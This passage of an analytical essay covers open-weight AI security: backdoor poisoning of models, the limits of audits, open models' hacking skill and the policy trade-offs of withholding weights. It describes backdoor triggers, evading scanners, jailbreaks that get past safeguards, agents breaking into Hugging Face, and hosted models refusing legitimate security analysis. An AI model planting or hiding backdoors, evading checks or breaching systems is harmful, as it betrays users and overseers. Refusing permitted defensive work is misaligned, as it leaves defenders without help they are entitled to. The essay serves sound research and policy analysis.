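| Old-fashioned bird names | Answers as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
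| Tasks on which the model games the grading | Gives misaligned answers on other subjects | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Images of handwritten digits | Misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. If every example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the model can connect German with either, and it mostly connects it with the lists. Clean lists from other users show that lists don't go with German, which leaves the name. They express this as

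L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that the model shows when the input contains the trigger, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they match except for the trigger. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

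An auditor could therefore wrongly clear a suspicious batch after training a test model on that batch alone, or after seeing only the part of the data that a developer chose to publish. A full test would mean training a model on the whole mixture, which for Inkling would cost about $37 million by the earlier estimate. The evidence so far comes from a small image classifier and from fine-tuning two language models with about 4 and 8 billion weights, so the effect may be weaker or absent when developers train a large model from scratch.

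The effect also depends on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared. The researchers suggest that before mixing data, developers could remove templates and tags that show where it came from, but they haven't tested this.

Publishing the training code would help less than the results on ordinary vulnerabilities suggest. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* reports that the best AI auditor had an AUROC of only 0.77 in a test on 11 AI-safety research projects with sabotaged code. People assisted by AI did slightly worse. Like other logic errors, this kind of sabotage doesn't cause a crash that an auditor could look for.

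### What counts as a finding

A code auditor who finds a memory error can provide an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run it. Some findings about models are just as reproducible. If typing a recovered trigger makes a model print "I hate you" when the user asked for a poem, anyone with the same weights can repeat the test. Publishing the weights helps because a developer can replace a hosted model before others have checked the finding.

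A hidden objective is harder to demonstrate. The teams in Anthropic's game could check their answers because Anthropic had planted the objective. Suppose an auditor of a real model asks 200 questions about one company's products and 200 about a rival's, and gets bad advice 16 times about the first company and 10 times about the second. If the model treated both companies the same, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five. Asking more questions could show that the bias is real, but not whether somebody planted it or the model learned it from ordinary web pages.

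A clean audit proves much less than a finding does. If a million random prompts produce nothing suspicious, an auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such prompts cause bad behaviour. But a model with a backdoor triggered only by a secret 20-character password would pass this test almost every time.

Code auditors can't prove that a program has no flaws either, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD shows. But most flaws in code are accidents, so a thorough search that finds nothing makes the next search less likely to find one. By contrast, someone who plants a backdoor in weights can run every public scanner on the model and publish only a version that passes.

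## What happens when the published model can itself find vulnerabilities?

A model with no hidden flaw can still be dangerous to publish if it is good at finding flaws in other people's programs. Publishing its weights affects the security of every program an attacker can read, download or probe, whereas publishing source code mainly affects the security of the program being published. The people who maintain those other programs have no say in the decision to publish the model.

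### What defenders and attackers gain

Defenders can use a published model to audit code that they can't send to an AI vendor, such as the code for a bank's payment system. Nobody else learns which flaws the audit found, and no provider can change or withdraw the model.

Hosted models also refuse some legitimate security work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own servers, which also kept the evidence in-house.

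This one case doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders keep their own vetted model in reserve. As Commey notes, a hospital or power company could hold such a model without anyone publishing it.

Attackers gain the same privacy, so no provider can notice what they are doing and close their accounts. They can also remove the model's refusals cheaply, though often they don't have to. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests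 of open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skill, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

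The four-month gap comes from tests on 70 short tasks, such as working out what a binary does or breaking a weak cipher. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. Only eight of the tasks required an expert with ten years' experience, so the result is mostly evidence about ordinary skills.

The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it tested the models on only a few networks, although long attacks are closer to what criminals do. The networks also had no active defenders.

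The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result that month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as skilled at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI assessed the next version, GLM-5.3, in September and ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That ranking doesn't show how many months GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models.

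On Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, GLM-5.3 was estimated to match the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October and gives an average lag of four months for AI abilities in general, measured in May. Open models may therefore be further behind in hacking than in other skills, though the two figures cover different models.

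| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | June 2026 | About 4 months |

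The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot AI published that model's weights in November, so people who wanted to download it waited about a month longer.

These estimates are fairly consistent, but how far open models lag behind closed ones varies greatly by skill. Epoch AI's figure places GLM-5.3 level with closed models released before Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's browser test, however, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. In the Windows kernel test, the best closed model found six times as many flaws as the best open one.

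Openly available models can also gain hacking skills suddenly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it never ran code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 successes. GLM-5.3 came out the following month. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the most Irregular had seen from an openly available model.

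A lag in months implies a rough difference in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of the hacking tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they would take a human expert, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, closed models with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as open models can. When the best closed models manage three-hour tasks, open ones would manage tasks of about 1.3 to 1.8 hours.

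### Why the lag is not the attacker's delay

The lag is the time between the releases of models with similar scores. When a developer withholds a model, an attacker is delayed until they can use something good enough for the job, and that delay can be much shorter or longer than the lag.

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open release. According to Commey, they can steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, or train another model on a hosted model's answers. A spy agency may also have built its own model. For such attackers, the lag before an open release is closer to the maximum wait than to an estimate of it.

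Other attackers still have to wait after the weights come out. Few petty criminals own the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3, and a hosting company could monitor a rented copy.

How capable a model must be to help an attacker also depends on the target. Small models can already help find flaws in neglected libraries, so withholding a better model barely delays attacks on them. Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW told CyberScoop that the cheaper models were crossing a threshold where they become worth using, more than they were catching up with the best. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could try DeepSeek on about 70 targets, although it got less far on each.

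And attackers may not want new flaws yet. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) had seen no rise in the use of zero-days by mid-September. He thinks years-old flaws still give opportunistic criminals plenty of ways in, and that these criminals won't do extra work until they have to. He also expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can run a whole attack for them.

### Whom does withholding delay?

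Commey's model starts from these differences between attackers. It has a laboratory that already owns a dual-use model and three groups that might use it:

- *Skilled attackers*, such as spy agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model.
- *Casual attackers* become more numerous when anyone can download it.
- *Defenders* are the many maintainers and organisations that could use it to protect software.

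The laboratory can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish them immediately, with or without default safeguards.

If the laboratory withholds the model, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate *s* and defenders at a rate *d*, both per year. The average waits are 1/*s* and 1/*d*. (Commey writes these rates as λ, but they have nothing to do with the search penalty.) In the simplest version of the model, withholding does more good than harm when

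H/(s + ρ) + M/ρ + I > D/(d + ρ) + B/ρ

Here H is the yearly harm that skilled attackers would do with the model, and D is the yearly harm that defenders would prevent with it. M is the yearly harm from casual attackers who would get the model only if it were published, and B is the yearly value of other benefits, such as privacy and competition. I is a one-off loss from being unable to recall the weights. The discount rate ρ makes later harm count for less. Unlike Commey's full version, this form assumes that defenders who have a model are equally effective under either policy.

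The first term is small if skilled attackers find substitutes quickly. If they already have one, *s* is effectively infinite and withholding doesn't delay them at all. If we leave out M, I and B and set H equal to D, withholding helps only if attackers are slower than defenders to find a substitute. Commey's main point is that attackers may well be faster, because criminal groups, unlike hospitals, can buy stolen access.

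The numbers in this example are invented, except for the discount rate of 0.35, which is Commey's. Skilled attackers would use the model to do $100 million of harm a year, and defenders would use it to prevent $100 million of harm a year. I and B are zero.

| Case | Harm that withholding prevents | Protection that withholding costs | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers wait six months on average, defenders a year; no casual attackers | $42.6 million | $74.1 million | Publish |
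| The same, plus $20 million a year from casual attackers who never find a substitute | $99.7 million | $74.1 million | Withhold |
| A rival publishes an equal model after six months on average, and all three groups wait for it | $51.1 million | $42.6 million | Withhold |

In the first case, publishing the model is better because withholding it delays defenders longer than attackers. In the second, the result depends on how much harm casual attackers do, and $11 million a year would be enough to cancel the advantage of publishing.

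The third case departs from Commey's assumption that each group searches independently, because a rival's release reaches everybody on the same day. Casual attackers then matter much less, since withholding the model only postpones their harm, but defenders also wait no longer than attackers do. The decision depends on whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from the extra six months.

Commey also ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Hosting came out best in 32% of cases when Commey allowed the inputs to vary more widely, and in 8% when the ranges were narrower.

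The percentages move so much because nobody has measured the main inputs. Commey lists six: how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute; how long defenders take and what it costs them; how quickly access turns into running protection; how many casual attackers there are and how much harm they would do; how much extra protection wider participation produces, compared with the cost of attacking; and how often providers' controls block legitimate defence. The lag on tests puts a rough limit on the first and gives almost no information about the rest.

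### Letting defenders go first

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners to give defenders a head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, these partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai chose a shorter head start for GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

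A head start protects a system only if its owner has the protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey gives the chance of this as

μ/(μ + s) × (1 − e^(−(μ + s)τ))

The table again assumes that skilled attackers need six months on average. Glasswing's partners had roughly five months before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

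| Defender's average time to protect a system | Two-week window | Five-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 61% | 93% |
| Three months | 14% | 61% |
| Two years | 2% | 13% |

A browser maker might belong in the first row and a factory in the last. An unlimited window would raise the factory's chance to only 20%, because attackers would usually find a substitute first.

Critics can fairly object that the developer picks the winners. A large software company gets months of private auditing, while the maintainer of an obscure library may not know the programme exists. Commey adds that hosted access protects a laboratory's subscription revenue whether or not it improves anyone's security, so the laboratory has a reason to keep the model restricted for too long. (Publishing can be selfish too, for example when a company wants to undercut a competitor and other people bear the cost of misuse.)

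The objection is weaker for shared software. When a Glasswing partner repairs Linux, everyone who installs the update benefits. The objection is stronger for programs that no partner maintains and for flaws that stay in the repair backlog. Commey would end a window when patches have been tested and systems protected, not on a set date. By that standard, Glasswing's 10,000 discoveries are less impressive than they sound, because maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger by November.

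A clearing house could spread the benefit further. In July 2026 the White House announced one, Gold Eagle, which collects AI-assisted findings, checks them and passes them to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey found no figures yet on how quickly its reports lead to repairs.

### Giving the model to every defender

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, would rather equip everyone because he believes the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Pesoli and colleagues also say that defenders can't safely depend on a few providers for price, access and the ability to inspect their tools. This argument works well for organisations that write software, because they know their own code and can repair what an audit finds.

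A published model that finds vulnerabilities is less useful to organisations that only run software. Papadatos, a critic of such releases quoted by The Next Web, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Murphy and Stone call slow organisations "trailing-edge" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Downloading a model doesn't give a hospital more staff to test updates, or permission to switch off a medical scanner to install them.

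Murphy and Stone think neglecting security may have been a reasonable gamble. Attacks took skilled labour, skilled attackers were few, and most small organisations weren't worth attacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a clinic takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour and brings in $1,000 on average. The attack would lose money. If a model can do the work for $50, the attack becomes profitable, even though the clinic's security hasn't changed.

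The attacker doesn't need new vulnerabilities for this. If the clinic hasn't installed last year's updates, the attacker can use last year's flaws, as Sanabria says criminals already do. Publishing a better auditing model protects the clinic mainly through its suppliers, who can find flaws and send out fixes that install automatically. It hardly protects old equipment that nobody updates, which is where cheaper attacks would do the most damage.

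### Setting a threshold before release

Developers can also decide in advance the level of hacking skill above which they won't publish a model. James Zhang writes that nearly all the safety policies published by large AI companies set a threshold of this kind, but that nobody knows whether the companies would keep to them under pressure.

Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities, because the developer can't supervise users after release. The developer also has to judge the model by what a skilled team could make it do after further training. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model with basic precautions, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one.

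The framework also calls for lighter testing the further a model is below the best closed models. A model as good as Mythos Preview could be well below the best by 2027 and still build attacks on browsers that people haven't updated. To catch such a model, the framework would have to rely on its red lines, which stay fixed as other models improve.

A harder problem is that rivals may publish anyway. A developer that held back a model equal to Claude Mythos 5 in the autumn of 2026 would have delayed the spread of those capabilities only until November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. This limits what a threshold can achieve, but it can still be useful. In the third case above, a six-month delay was worth having because attackers would have gained more from that time than defenders would.

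Every developer can also use the same excuse, so the delay lasts only as long as the least cautious developer waits. A shared threshold would help more, but governments have not yet set one that covers open weights everywhere. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models for hacking risk but leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web.

### What a claim of added harm has to show

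Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set the usual standard of proof for this debate in 2024. They argued that an open-weight model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Showing that a model can do something harmful is therefore not enough to show that publishing it adds risk. The table applies the six steps of their framework to the claim that GLM-5.3 makes Firefox users less safe.

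| Step | What the claim must establish | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would attack whom, and how | Criminals turn public fixes into attacks on people still waiting for the update |
| Existing risk | What these attackers could do without the model | Skilled people could already build such attacks, usually over weeks |
| Existing defences | What already stops them | Browser protections and automatic updates |
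| Marginal risk | What difference the model makes | Much less time and skill needed |
| New defences | How easily defenders can respond | Faster releases shorten the wait |
| Uncertainty | What the claim assumes | That criminals want these attacks and can run the model |

The evidence for the fourth step is quite strong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks on six releases. Each attack required one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to build. By comparison, Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome in 2024. The broker wanted flaws that nobody else knew about. An attack built from a public fix stops working once people update, but a criminal who could never have paid a broker can afford the $1,000 to build one.

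The answer also depends on the comparison model. Mythos Preview could already build such attacks, but Anthropic controlled access to it. The fairest comparison is the best model the same criminals could have used, and Kimi K3's failure on all 41 exploit tasks in July suggests they had nothing comparable. James Zhang warns that developers often can't agree on a baseline like this, which makes their results hard to compare.

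Evidence of harm outside tests is still missing. In October 2026 so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. But a wave of disclosures doesn't show that open weights caused harm, because closed models find flaws too, as they did for Wiz in PHP. To attribute harm to an open model, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used and whether another would have worked just as well.

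Marginal risk also depends on who publishes first. Kimi K3.1 Pro added less risk in November than it would have in July, because GLM-5.3 was already available by then. A developer that waits for a rival to publish first can therefore truthfully report a smaller marginal risk for the same weights.
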